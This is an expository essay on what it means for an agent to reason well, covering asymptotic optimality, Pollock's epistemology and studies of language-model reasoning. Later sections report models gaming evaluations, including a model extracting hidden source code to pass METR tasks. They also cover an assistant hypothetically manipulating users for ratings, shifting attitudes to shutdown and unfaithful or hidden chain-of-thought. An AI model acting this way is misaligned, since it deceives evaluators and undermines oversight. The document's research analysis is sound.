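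An agent's prior can affect its behavior forever. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior for any computable policy. Under this prior, the agent believes that if it ever departs from the policy, it will probably get zero reward forever after. If it puts the probability of this punishment at 91%, departing from the policy is worth at most 0.09. If it expects the policy to yield 0.33, it keeps following it. While it does, it gets no evidence against its belief about the punishment, so the 91% never changes. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such an agent could get only a third of the bits right forever, when random guessing would get half.

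In the estimation problem, the effect of the bad start vanished as n grew, since 3/n goes to zero. Here the effect persists, because a bad assumption stops the agent from gathering the evidence that would correct it. The natural remedy is to require the agent to explore enough that it eventually acts optimally, whatever its prior.

### Why an agent in a trap counts as optimal

Let V* be the best value available from the agent's present situation and V the value of what it does. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, V* − V goes to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over time go to zero. Suppose one slot machine pays out two-thirds of the time and another one-third. An agent that plays the worse machine on turns 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes that mistake only 20 times in the first million turns.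 It is weakly optimal here but not strongly optimal, because the mistakes never stop.

Leike and Hutter list strong asymptotic optimality as impossible. Cohen, Hutter and a colleague later described an agent called Inq that achieves this optimality if it discounts future rewards at a constant rate or in a similar way.

Both definitions compare the agent with the best it could do from where it is now. If a robot drives down a staircase and smashes itself, it gets no reward whatever it does next. V* and V are then both zero, so the robot counts as optimal from then on. We could instead compare the agent with the best it could have done from the start, but that standard may be unattainable. If a corridor ends in two doors, one of which leads to a pit, and nothing indicates which, no rule for choosing a door is sure to avoid the pit.

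Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that the problem goes beyond forgiving agents that fall into traps. Asymptotically optimal agents have to keep taking risks that lead them there. The argument for strong optimality runs as follows:

1. Suppose the robot keeps finding itself at the top of the stairs but tries driving down them only finitely many times.
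2. There is a computable environment that looks exactly the same up to that point, but in which one more try would bring the highest possible reward forever.
3. The robot never makes that further try, so it sees the same things and behaves in the same way in both environments.
4. In the second environment it therefore passes up the highest possible reward again and again, and V* − V doesn't go to zero.
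5. So a strongly asymptotically optimal robot must go on trying the stairs, and everything else that a program could do in a recurring situation, infinitely often.

If each try carries at least a 1% risk of destruction, the robot has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. With probability 1, it either destroys itself or reaches a situation where it no longer has recurring opportunities to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that couldn't even destroy itself would have lost much of its power to act. Their proof assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-perfect rewards forever, but they say the result holds for existing asymptotically optimal agents without this assumption. A slightly weaker result holds for weak asymptotic optimality.

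Much research on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can always return to any earlier state. This assumption is reasonable for many games but not for a robot that could fall down a staircase.

An agent that weighs its chances can sensibly fail the asymptotic standard. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives 0 before some unknown time and 1 from then on, with an even chance that this time never comes. Trying the second action once at the start is worth about 0.59 in expectation, so it is better than always playing safe. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent does better to stop trying. If the action does start giving rewards later, the agent will miss them forever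 and so fail the standard, even though stopping was the right choice given what it knew.

Designers face a dilemma. An agent that stops exploring when the odds look poor may never correct the mistakes in its prior, but one that explores enough to be sure of correcting them will eventually run into every danger it can reach.

Cohen and colleagues propose a solution that keeps a limit standard but measures the agent against a mentor, who might be a human. Their agent, Mentee, doesn't explore by itself but sometimes hands control to the mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that in the limit Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps, it outperformed both the asymptotically optimal agents and a weak mentor.

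Mentee is guaranteed to match its mentor eventually, but not by any particular date, so a designer with a deadline would still have to test it. Mentee also relies on its mentor to avoid disaster while exploring. If the mentor drives a robot down the stairs, the robot is no safer than if it had tried them itself.

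## Whether a procedure can be good apart from where it leads

An agent's first million answers can violate a procedural standard but not a limit standard. However, defenders of a procedural standard need to explain what makes one way of reasoning better than another, because an agent can follow bad rules just as carefully as good ones.

In *Epistemic Norms*, Pollock (1987) complained that existing theories of the same general kind as his own were "incomplete and ad hoc". They listed rules that seemed right, such as "if something looks red to you, you may believe that it is red", without explaining why those rules were right.

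### A brain lesion and a church bell

Plantinga's main objection to Pollock, in *Pollockian Quasi-Internalism*, is a case in which fallout from a missile test gives a man called Paul a brain lesion. Whenever Paul hears what sounds like a church bell, he comes to believe that its source is orange. The lesion has given him a new rule, and he follows it perfectly. At the time, Pollock defined a belief as justified if the person holds it in conformity with their own rules, so Paul's belief is justified by that definition. If the bell happens to be orange, his belief is also true, but he is nowhere near knowing it.

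Pollock can avoid part of this objection because, as he says in *Epistemology, rationality, and cognition*, he isn't trying to analyse knowledge. But the objection can be made without mentioning knowledge. Suppose a memory fault changes one of a robot's rules, so that it now infers "orange" from the sound of a bell. It still follows its rules as faithfully as an undamaged copy does. If reasoning well is just following your own rules, the two robots reason equally well.

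Defining a justified belief as one that follows the agent's own rules is even less useful for some artificial agents than for people. In *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, Pollock asks why people can break their own rules, as they do in wishful thinking, and why a designer shouldn't build an agent that can't. He says he doesn't know. Such an agent would always follow its rules, so all its beliefs would count as justified, whatever rules its designer or a memory fault had given it.

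In the 1980s, Pollock replied that cases like Paul's are impossible. He held that a concept is defined by what counts as a reason for applying it and what you may conclude once you have applied it. On this view, if Paul's rules for using a concept differ from ours, he has a different concept, and his belief about the bell is not that it is orange. People can make mistakes in following their rules, but two people can never have conflicting rules for the same concept.

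Plantinga answers that this doesn't follow, even if the concept of orange couldn't have had different correct rules. Causing severe pain for fun may be wrong by its nature, but someone whose principles allow it can still do it. Pollock's reply also has strange consequences. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus advised people to stop believing what their senses suggest. If Pollock is right, anyone who managed this would lose the concepts needed to understand the advice. Most of us learn to be more sceptical of what politicians tell us, which changes our rules, and it is hard to believe that we swap one concept for another each time.

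Pollock's reply has some force when the damage is extensive. If the robot applied "orange" only to bells, never to anything it saw through its camera, and drew no conclusions about colour, we could reasonably say the word no longer meant orange. But if it has hundreds of other rules intact and still sorts oranges from lemons by sight, it plainly has a bad rule about orange, and something other than conformity has to make that rule bad.

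### What makes a rule a bad one

For people, Pollock usually appeals to human competence, the ability to reason correctly that people have even when they make mistakes. Hitchcock (1999), in *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality*, mostly agrees with Pollock but points out that a description of human competence is like a description of how a car works. When the driver turns the steering wheel left, the car should go left. This is a norm of sorts, but it leaves open whether a steering wheel is a good way to steer. Evolution may not have made people good reasoners, since it also gave us the appendix, and Hitchcock asks what similar leftovers there might be in the way we reason. Defending our reasoning by appeal to evolution would also be circular, because scientists used our rules of reasoning to establish the theory.

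Letting agents check their own rules doesn't solve the problem either. An abstract in *Publications* (Pollock, 2013), a list of his papers, traces the authority of rational rules to our built-in tendency to want to correct our reasoning when we notice that it was irrational. But Paul wouldn't notice anything wrong. Pollock made much the same point in 1987, when he observed that someone who reviews their own reasoning for wishful thinking may think wishfully during the review too, and so approve the original mistake.

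Reflective equilibrium is a more elaborate self-check, in which you adjust your general rules and your judgments about particular inferences until they agree. Stephen Stich argues in *Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity* that we can't use this method to choose among different ways of thinking. Paul's case suggests one reason, since his rule and his judgments about particular bells already agree.

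A reliability standard easily rules out Paul's reasoning, because most things that sound like church bells aren't orange. *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality* develops a theory of this kind for agents with limits, based on the idea that it is rational to believe something if and only if you can have a reliably held belief about it. Suppose X is an undiscovered mathematical theorem that is extremely hard to prove. An ideal mind would prove X without effort and should believe it. Hughes, the paper's author, would only be guessing, so he should suspend judgment. But X is necessarily true, so a person whose method was simply to believe X could never go wrong. Hughes therefore has to describe methods more broadly, for instance as guessing about hard theorems.

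What an agent "can" do depends on what we hold fixed. Hughes quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who said that he could speak Finnish, unlike an ape, because he had the right larynx and nervous system, but that he couldn't work as an interpreter in Helsinki. Similarly, a program that searches for proofs may be unable to reach a reliable belief about X if we hold its deadline fixed, and then it should suspend judgment. If we hold only its code fixed, it can eventually prove any theorem that has a proof, and Hughes's test becomes a limit standard.

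In 1987 Pollock distinguished two ways of using reliability in an account of rules for belief. The rules might mention it, as in "believe whatever a reliable process produces", or someone might use it to choose rules that don't mention it. He compared this to the difference between judging each action by its consequences and judging moral rules by theirs. He claimed to refute both versions. Lopes (2013) argues in *John Pollock, externalismo epistêmico, e a naturalização da justificação* that Pollock's reasons don't give his theory an advantage over reliabilism.

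Pollock later held that designers should judge a way of forming beliefs by how much it helps the agent. This is close to the second version, since designers still choose rules by their results, but they look for success instead of reliability. Choosing rules by their results seems right, because a designer can test a robot's camera before deciding which rules to install.

Plantinga proposes that rules of reasoning are like the specifications for a machine. A van's specifications might require its engine to idle at 1,500 rpm after a cold start and slow down once the coolant is warm. He thinks Pollock was moving towards this view when he compared rules of reasoning to a program. On this view, the damaged robot's rule about bells is bad because it isn't in the robot's specifications. But a careless designer could have included it. Plantinga excludes such designs by requiring that the relevant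 part of the design be successfully aimed at truth, which is again a condition on results.

Defenders of fair procedures face a similar choice. Tossing a coin is perfectly fair to both sides, so they need another reason for the purchasing program to hold a dispute about the contract instead. They could argue that disputes reach the right conclusion more often, but that appeals to outcomes. Or they could argue that the supplier is owed reasons for the decision, whether or not it is correct. This argument doesn't depend on outcomes and makes sense for contracts and refunds, but it doesn't apply to a robot working out whether a wire is red, because nobody is owed an explanation there.

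Judging a procedure by whether it converges on warranted beliefs still judges it by a limit, and doesn't identify the bad rule. If nothing in the damaged robot's memory counts against inferring that a bell is orange, then "this bell is orange" is warranted for it, and it could reason forever without changing its mind. Convergence is a good test of how an agent manages its reasoning, but it takes the rules of inference for granted.

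A defender of procedural standards can judge a piece of reasoning without looking at its result if the rules are already set. But when the agent is artificial and needn't reason as people do, choosing those rules for questions of fact seems to require looking at results.

### Commitments that nobody has worked out

Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, assessed reasoning without reference to results or time. He distinguished what an agent is committed to believing from how well it lives up to that commitment. An agent that fully believes the axioms of arithmetic is committed to all their consequences, including theorems that nobody will ever prove. If it hasn't worked out one of these consequences, its performance falls short of its commitment. Working it out improves the agent's performance without changing the commitment, whereas a new observation can change what the agent is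 committed to.

Levi resists treating unfinished computation as a change in what it is rational to believe. If an agent's axioms settle a digit of π, the agent is committed to that digit before calculating it. Similarly, the entries in a company's ledger fix the total before anyone adds them up. If an accountant reports one total one day and a different one the next from the same entries, the company hasn't gained or lost money, and at least one of the totals is wrong. Levi doesn't demand the impossible, but he thinks agents should improve their performance when they can do so with reasonable effort or expense, for example through training or by using a calculator.

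Levi's commitments go beyond competence in Pollock's sense, because nobody knows how to prove every theorem. They also differ from warranted beliefs, which can rest on defeasible reasons. Levi treats a generalisation like "all swans are white" as something an agent decides to add to its beliefs, after weighing the value of the information against the risk of error. But the commitments of an agent that only does deductive logic, with a complete set of rules, are exactly the conclusions it would reach if it reasoned forever.

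A proceduralist can reply that an agent placing a bet needs to know which ways of falling short are better than others. Suppose two robots must bet on whether a remote digit of π is a 7. The first assigns a probability of 10% to its being a 7, and the second is certain that it is, for no reason. The first robot is more sensible, even if the digit turns out to be a 7 and the second robot's belief matched its commitment.

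Frank Ramsey's account of reasonable belief explains why. According to Plantinga's *Reliabilism*, Ramsey proposed in 1926 that the reasonable degree of belief is roughly the proportion of true beliefs among those produced by the same habit. A habit of expecting a 7 whenever you can't compute the digit would be right about one time in ten. Ramsey's standard therefore favours the first robot, but it does so on the basis of the habit's results.

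Levi could accept the advice and say that it concerns the robots' performance, not what they are committed to believing. The disagreement would then be partly about which of these to call rational belief. His distinction between performance and commitment helps explain why someone who finishes a calculation has corrected their view instead of merely replacing it, but it is much less useful for ranking agents that haven't finished.

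### Coming as close as possible to the ideal

An agent can get closer to the ideal and do worse as a result. So even if agents should live up to their commitments as far as they can, it doesn't necessarily follow that they should get as close to the ideal as possible, though that conclusion seems natural. Hughes describes one group of theories of bounded rationality, including Julia Staffel's work, as relaxing or approximating the standards for ideal Bayesian agents.

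Suppose two horses, Ash and Birch, are in a race that one of them must win, and Ash has a 60% chance. A betting program values a ticket that pays $100 if Ash wins at $90, and the matching ticket on Birch at $60. These prices are incoherent, because the program would pay $150 for a pair of tickets that always pays exactly $100. The program detects this and fixes it by lowering Ash's price to $40. A sponsor then offers the program one free ticket of its choice.

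| Repair | Price for Ash | Price for Birch | Sure loss if it buys both | Free ticket it chooses | Average value of that ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $90 | $60 | $50 | Ash | $60 |
| lower Ash only | $40 | $60 | none | Birch | $40 |
| cut both by a third | $60 | $40 | none | Ash | $60 |

Lowering Ash's price alone makes the program fully coherent but costs it $20 on average. The program had overvalued both horses by half, so the errors cancelled out when it compared them. A smaller cut to Ash's price can cause the same loss, because the program switches to Birch once it values Ash below $60. Economists call this the problem of the second best, after work by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster in 1956. When one condition for the best outcome isn't met, meeting more of the others can make the outcome worse.

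The repair does protect the program from anyone who would sell it both tickets at its own prices. Suppose the program meets such a seller on some days and the sponsor on the others. The repair saves $50 each day it meets the seller and costs $20 each day it meets the sponsor, so the repair is worthwhile only if the seller comes on more than two days in seven. Whether this step towards the ideal is an improvement therefore depends on the bets the program will face.

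In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Staffel identifies ways of reducing incoherence that are guaranteed to bring benefits such as greater accuracy. She doesn't claim that every step towards coherence helps. Cutting both prices by a third is one of the guaranteed repairs. If we treat the prices as probabilities, so that $90 becomes 0.9, and measure inaccuracy by adding up the squared errors, the cut reduces the program's inaccuracy from 0.37 to 0.32 if Ash wins, and from 0.97 to 0.72 if Birch wins. Lowering only Ash's price reduces inaccuracy to 0.32 if Birch wins but nearly doubles it, to 0.72, if Ash wins.

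The program can cut both prices without access to the horses' true chances. The cut keeps the program's existing ranking, which could be wrong, so the program may still choose the worse ticket. Finding a good repair is also much harder for thousands of connected beliefs than for two.

The ideal can still be worth studying. In *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022), Jennifer Carr defends the study of pure rationality as distinct from the study of norms that most people can satisfy. If these studies are distinct, a good theory of the ideal need not tell us which of two imperfect agents is reasoning better.

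### When the limit gives no single target

If endless reasoning has no final result, an agent can't approach one. In an *Appendix* on Pollock's account of knowledge, Plantinga describes an argument whose status never settles. Pollock's test for knowledge is roughly whether your argument would remain undefeated if every truth were available as a premise. Suppose that, unknown to everyone, Caesar had scrambled eggs on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. You have no opinion about his breakfast, and you are aware that you have none.

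The test adds "Caesar had scrambled eggs" to the beliefs you can argue from, which yields an argument that you do believe it. This argument and your own defeat each other. Under Pollock's 1987 rules, both flip between in and out forever, as the two technicians' conclusions did. The rules therefore imply that you don't know that you have no opinion about Caesar's breakfast, although surely you do know this.

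Plantinga thinks a small change would probably fix the definition, such as applying the rule about your own beliefs only to beliefs you have. Calculating more levels would never reveal the need for this change. The flipping also doesn't determine whether an argument that flips counts as defeated. Pollock counts it as defeated. If we instead counted an argument as undefeated whenever it keeps coming back in, both arguments would be undefeated, and you would be justified in believing both that you have an opinion about the eggs and that you don't.

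Other reasoners do settle, but on a view that depends on the order in which they considered the arguments. Suppose a program accepts every conclusion it has a reason for, unless that conclusion contradicts one it has already accepted, and never retracts any. If two equally reliable technicians disagree about the colour of a lamp, the program permanently believes whichever report it reads first. After 10 such unrelated disagreements, it could end up with any of 1,024 sets of beliefs. Pollock's rule of collective defeat prevents this by having the program believe neither technician in each case.

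Collective defeat doesn't help a reasoner that adds up the strengths of its reasons. Suppose a robot has infinitely many reasons for a claim, with strengths 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, and infinitely many against it, with strengths 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on. It keeps a running total, adding the reasons for and subtracting the reasons against, and takes each side's reasons from strongest to weakest:

| Order in which the robot considers its reasons | Where the total settles | Final view |
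|---|---|---|
| one for, one against, and so on | 0.69 | accepts the claim |
| one for, four against, and so on | 0 | no opinion |
| one for, nine against, and so on | −0.41 | rejects the claim |

The robot eventually considers every reason in all three cases. Bernhard Riemann proved that a series like this can be rearranged to sum to any number. The reasons therefore have no total that is independent of their order, so the robot can't discover one by thinking for longer.

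The problem disappears if all the strengths add up to a finite amount, as they would if each reason were half as strong as the one before it, because every order then gives the same total. Pollock instead avoids the problem by denying that separate arguments for a conclusion can support it more strongly than the best of them does alone. Many people will find this hard to accept, since two independent witnesses usually seem better than one. Pollock later accepted that several weak defeaters can sometimes combine to defeat an argument that none of them could defeat alone. A designer who thinks that reasons add up has to choose the order in which the robot considers them, and in a case like this one that order determines what the robot finally believes.

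## What tests of language models show about steps, answers and longer reasoning

A language model that solves a maths problem usually writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer. Researchers can therefore mark the steps and the answer separately, and they can make the model reason for longer to see whether its answer changes.

A model gives its final answer after finitely many steps and might give a different one with more steps, so even a correct answer is not a limit. Matching the answer key also differs from reaching a limit because the key lists true answers, and a model's reasoning could settle on a false one, as the swan program's did. Researchers who compare steps with answers are therefore comparing a procedural standard with one based on results, both at a finite stage.

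### Right answers from wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a model on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems whose answers are whole numbers. One version learned from only those of its own attempts that reached the right answer, and the other learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people.

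The researchers measured two kinds of error separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems answered incorrectly. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems with at least one wrong written step. Human annotators judged trace error on 200 problems per model.

| Training | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from attempts with right answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
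| Imitated written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The two versions gave correct answers about equally often, but the first made more mistakes in its steps. The annotators often disagreed about which steps were wrong. Counting only steps that both annotators marked as wrong, the trace error was 7.9% for the first version and 4.8% for the second. Counting steps that at least one annotator marked, it was 31.7% and 18.0%.

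In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses 6 a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and got the right answer, 12.

Uesato and colleagues expected correct steps and correct answers to go together more often in maths than elsewhere, because a wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant might manipulate users into giving it higher satisfaction ratings.

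Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score solutions so that a system can pick the best of many attempts. They trained one only on whether each solution's final answer was right. Its scores agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time, probably because recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. Using such a reward model in training, instead of checking answers directly, cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. Training on results can therefore improve the steps too, though they warn that this may not hold outside maths.

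### Marking every step

On harder problems, marking the steps also produced better answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition-style maths problems, and trained a reward model on the labels. A second model then generated many solutions to each test problem. The reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the researchers chose the solution with the highest product of these probabilities. A solution with ten steps, each 98% likely to be correct, would score about 82%.

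A reward model trained with process supervision, which gives feedback on each reasoning step, picked solutions with the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On questions from recent maths and science exams, it picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two models had different training data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same data for both methods.

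However, Lightman and colleagues scored both reward models by final answers, so the chosen solutions could still contain bad steps. They showed that checking steps is a good way to find right answers, which is a reason to use the procedure for its results.

Step labels often depend on final answers as well. Human labelling is expensive, and *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a cheaper method, in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given step. If 18 of 20 continuations reach the right answer, the step gets a high score. A wrong step could then score well if later steps easily correct it, and a valid step could score badly if the rest of the solution is difficult.

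Rewarding only the steps can also cause problems. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a very small model rewarded only for its steps often contradicted itself over a long solution, even though each step looked plausible. A mixture of 90% step rewards and 10% answer rewards did better than answer rewards alone, with valid written reasoning in 60% of cases compared with 40%, but this result comes from only 45 questions.

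### Judging the reasoning behind a right answer

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a leading example of training on final answers. Later that year, the company's paper *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reported that such training had brought models close to perfect scores in competitions that mark only answers, but that the models still often wrote invalid proofs and often judged invalid proofs to be valid.

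A proof has no final number to check, so Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to predict the marks that experts would give. A complete proof got 1, one with minor errors 0.5, and one with a fatal error 0. This recreated the original problem, because the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark while complaining about a fault that wasn't there. They therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the faults were real. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its marks stayed just as accurate. (The second checker measured this quality itself, and its scores had been part of the verifier's reward, so the improvement may look larger than it was.)

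The finished system wrote proofs, then checked and revised them, often many times. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts marked its proofs, so this is good evidence that a system trained to write sound steps can also get excellent results.

General-purpose models are still unreliable judges of reasoning. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took correct solutions to maths problems and spoiled the reasoning without changing the answer. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the solution with a circular argument. They then gave nine models instructions and six graded examples, and asked them to grade the solutions.

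| | Solved the problems | Marked down bad reasoning with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | at least 94.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | at least 94.7% | 51.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (the best of the nine) | at least 94.7% | 83.4% |
| 195 people | 80.8% | 74.5% |

When the answer was wrong as well, every model marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions. The comparison with people is rough, because people saw only the easier problems. They also did little better than chance when a step was missing, and it is debatable how much a solution may leave out. But some of the models' failures are hard to excuse. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a solution that cited an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and stated the answer without deriving it. It justified the grade by crediting the solution with an equation it didn't contain.

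Sun and colleagues then looked for the cause in four models whose internal workings they could inspect. They replaced the internal activity produced by the right answer with activity produced by a wrong answer, which often reversed the model's judgment of the reasoning. Because they changed this activity directly, the result is strong evidence that the answer affected how the models judged the steps.

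Researchers who use models to mark steps need to compare the models' marks with people's. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, the human experts' consensus was 67.7%, while the automatic grader Llama 4 Maverick gave 90.2%. The wording of the instructions also affects the marks. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that one set of instructions made models reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's performance by 27.3%.

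### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published three very different estimates of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a person, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

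GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves three fairly, fails three fairly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon would then be below 16 hours, about 16 hours or above 16 hours. METR's real estimates differed much more:

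| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR warns that none of these figures is a robust measurement of what the model can do. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably. METR judged from other evidence that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

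The verdict on the model depends on the standard, but even someone who cares only about results rather than reasoning could prefer the lowest score. A company that wants working software gets nothing from a program that passes the tests by finding the expected answers, so it should give cheating no value. The disagreement is then about the utility function, which bounded optimality leaves to the designer. A procedural standard would also require judging how well the model reasoned, and finding a way to cheat can take very competent reasoning.

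### When longer reasoning changes the answer

Reasoning for longer usually helps. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, tested Qwen3 on AIME 2025, a maths competition for secondary-school students. The model got 25.0% of the answers right without written reasoning and 58.3% with it. But many of its answers changed from right to wrong during the reasoning.

Caldarella and colleagues found these changes by cutting the written reasoning off after each step and making the model answer immediately. Qwen3 had a right answer at some stage but ended with a wrong one on 33.3% of the AIME problems and 22.1% of GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. InternS1 did the same on 33.3% of AIME and 20.3% of GPQA.

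If Qwen3 had always stopped at its first right answer, it would have scored 91.7% on AIME. No real system can do this, because finding the stopping point requires the answer key. Some of those early answers may also have been lucky guesses, but luck can't explain much of the AIME result because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Luck matters more on multiple-choice tests. On a question with four options, a model that guessed at random 16 times would have a 99% chance of picking the right answer at least once.

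A system without the answer key could stop when its answer has stayed the same for several steps. Caldarella and colleagues tried this with models that reason about images:

| When the model stops | Average number of steps | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| When it finishes by itself | 17.2 | 66.5% |
| After 5 steps with the same answer | 8.9 | 64.3% |
| After 2 steps with the same answer | 5.1 | 63.2% |

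An answer that has stayed the same for five steps may still change, sometimes for the better, and there is no sign of when it has settled. But someone with a deadline might willingly give up 2 percentage points of accuracy to halve the amount of reasoning.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one, the model is told that you have an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant probabilities, and has to say how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, which was the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving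 it examples of other students' grades largely corrected this.

The researchers first told models how much to reason. They also let models choose, sampled five responses to each question, and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The second method gave the most striking result. With five distracting statements in the fruit task, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was about 70% in its shortest responses and 30% in its longest. But a response may be long because the model has already gone wrong, and this drop didn't appear when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. Claude Opus 4 did worse with longer reasoning under both methods, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the decline.

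*Know When to Stop* (2026) found that longer responses were less accurate in 960 attempts by a small model at AIME problems. The same caution applies here, because harder problems tend to produce both longer responses and more mistakes.

Gema and colleagues chose their tasks to expose this weakness. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as the models reasoned for longer. On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as its reasoning budget increased, so stopping the measurements halfway would have given a misleading trend.

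Longer reasoning can also change answers to questions that have no answer key. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 how it felt about being switched off, the share of responses that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% with more reasoning. For OpenAI's o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%. It would be wrong to treat the response after the longest reasoning as the model's settled view, since even more reasoning might change it again.

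### Why no finite curve shows a limit

*s1* (2025), a study of ways to make models reason for longer, wrongly claims that a method whose accuracy keeps rising reaches 100% "in the limit". Accuracy can keep rising without reaching 80%. For example, if accuracy after n units of reasoning is 80 − 40/n per cent, it is 40% after one unit, 76% after ten and 79.6% after a hundred. The study reports that the methods it tested either levelled off or ran into technical limits.

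An accuracy curve that levels off as reasoning gets longer doesn't show that the model's answers have reached a limit. Any finite set of measurements is compatible with any later behaviour, just as a program's first million answers don't determine where it will settle. Accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right at two different reasoning lengths, it may have lost 15 right answers and gained 15 others. Researchers have to track the answer to each question to see this, and they can do so only for a finite time.

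It isn't clear what endless reasoning would mean for a language model. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If the oldest text drops out as the model writes more, and the model always writes the most probable next word, it will eventually repeat the same cycle forever, because only finitely many texts fit in the window. Its answer might stay the same throughout the cycle or keep changing. If the model instead picks words at random in proportion to their probability, as models often do, its answer might never settle.

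Pollock's warrant, by contrast, depends on all the arguments the agent could build, and a model that keeps losing its earlier text may never have all the relevant arguments available at once. A designer could give the model unlimited space for notes, but the result would then depend on how the model used them. Anyone applying a limit standard to a language model must first specify what counts as continuing its reasoning.

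### Whether the written steps are the real reasoning

To apply a procedural standard, we need to know how the agent reasoned. An assessor of Pollock's OSCAR can read the inference graph from which the program computes its beliefs. A language model's written steps, however, are only part of the process, because the network does most of its computing internally. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that the written steps might not represent the model's internal reasoning.

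Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) gives three reasons why written reasoning might be unfaithful. The model might write a justification for an answer it has already reached. The text might help the model compute the answer without describing how it does so. Or the text might contain information hidden from human readers.

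One way to test faithfulness is to change an important step and see whether the answer changes. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) is based on this idea. In the face-mask problem, a researcher could change "6 masks a day" to "7 masks a day" and let the model continue. If it still answered 12, it probably wasn't relying on that step. If it answered 14, the step had affected the answer. But the written reasoning could still be incomplete, because something the model never mentioned, such as a hint in the question, might also have affected the answer.

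According to *Transparency Disclosures*, no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some tests but use different methods, while Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically in its safety reports. Outside researchers often can't see a model's full written reasoning. Sun and colleagues had only summaries for some of the models they studied, although OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning.

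Written reasoning can be useful even if it isn't completely faithful. If a model writes down a plan to cheat, a monitor can catch it without knowing everything else that influenced the model. Whether the text is faithful is therefore a separate question from whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from it, a point *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) makes in its title.

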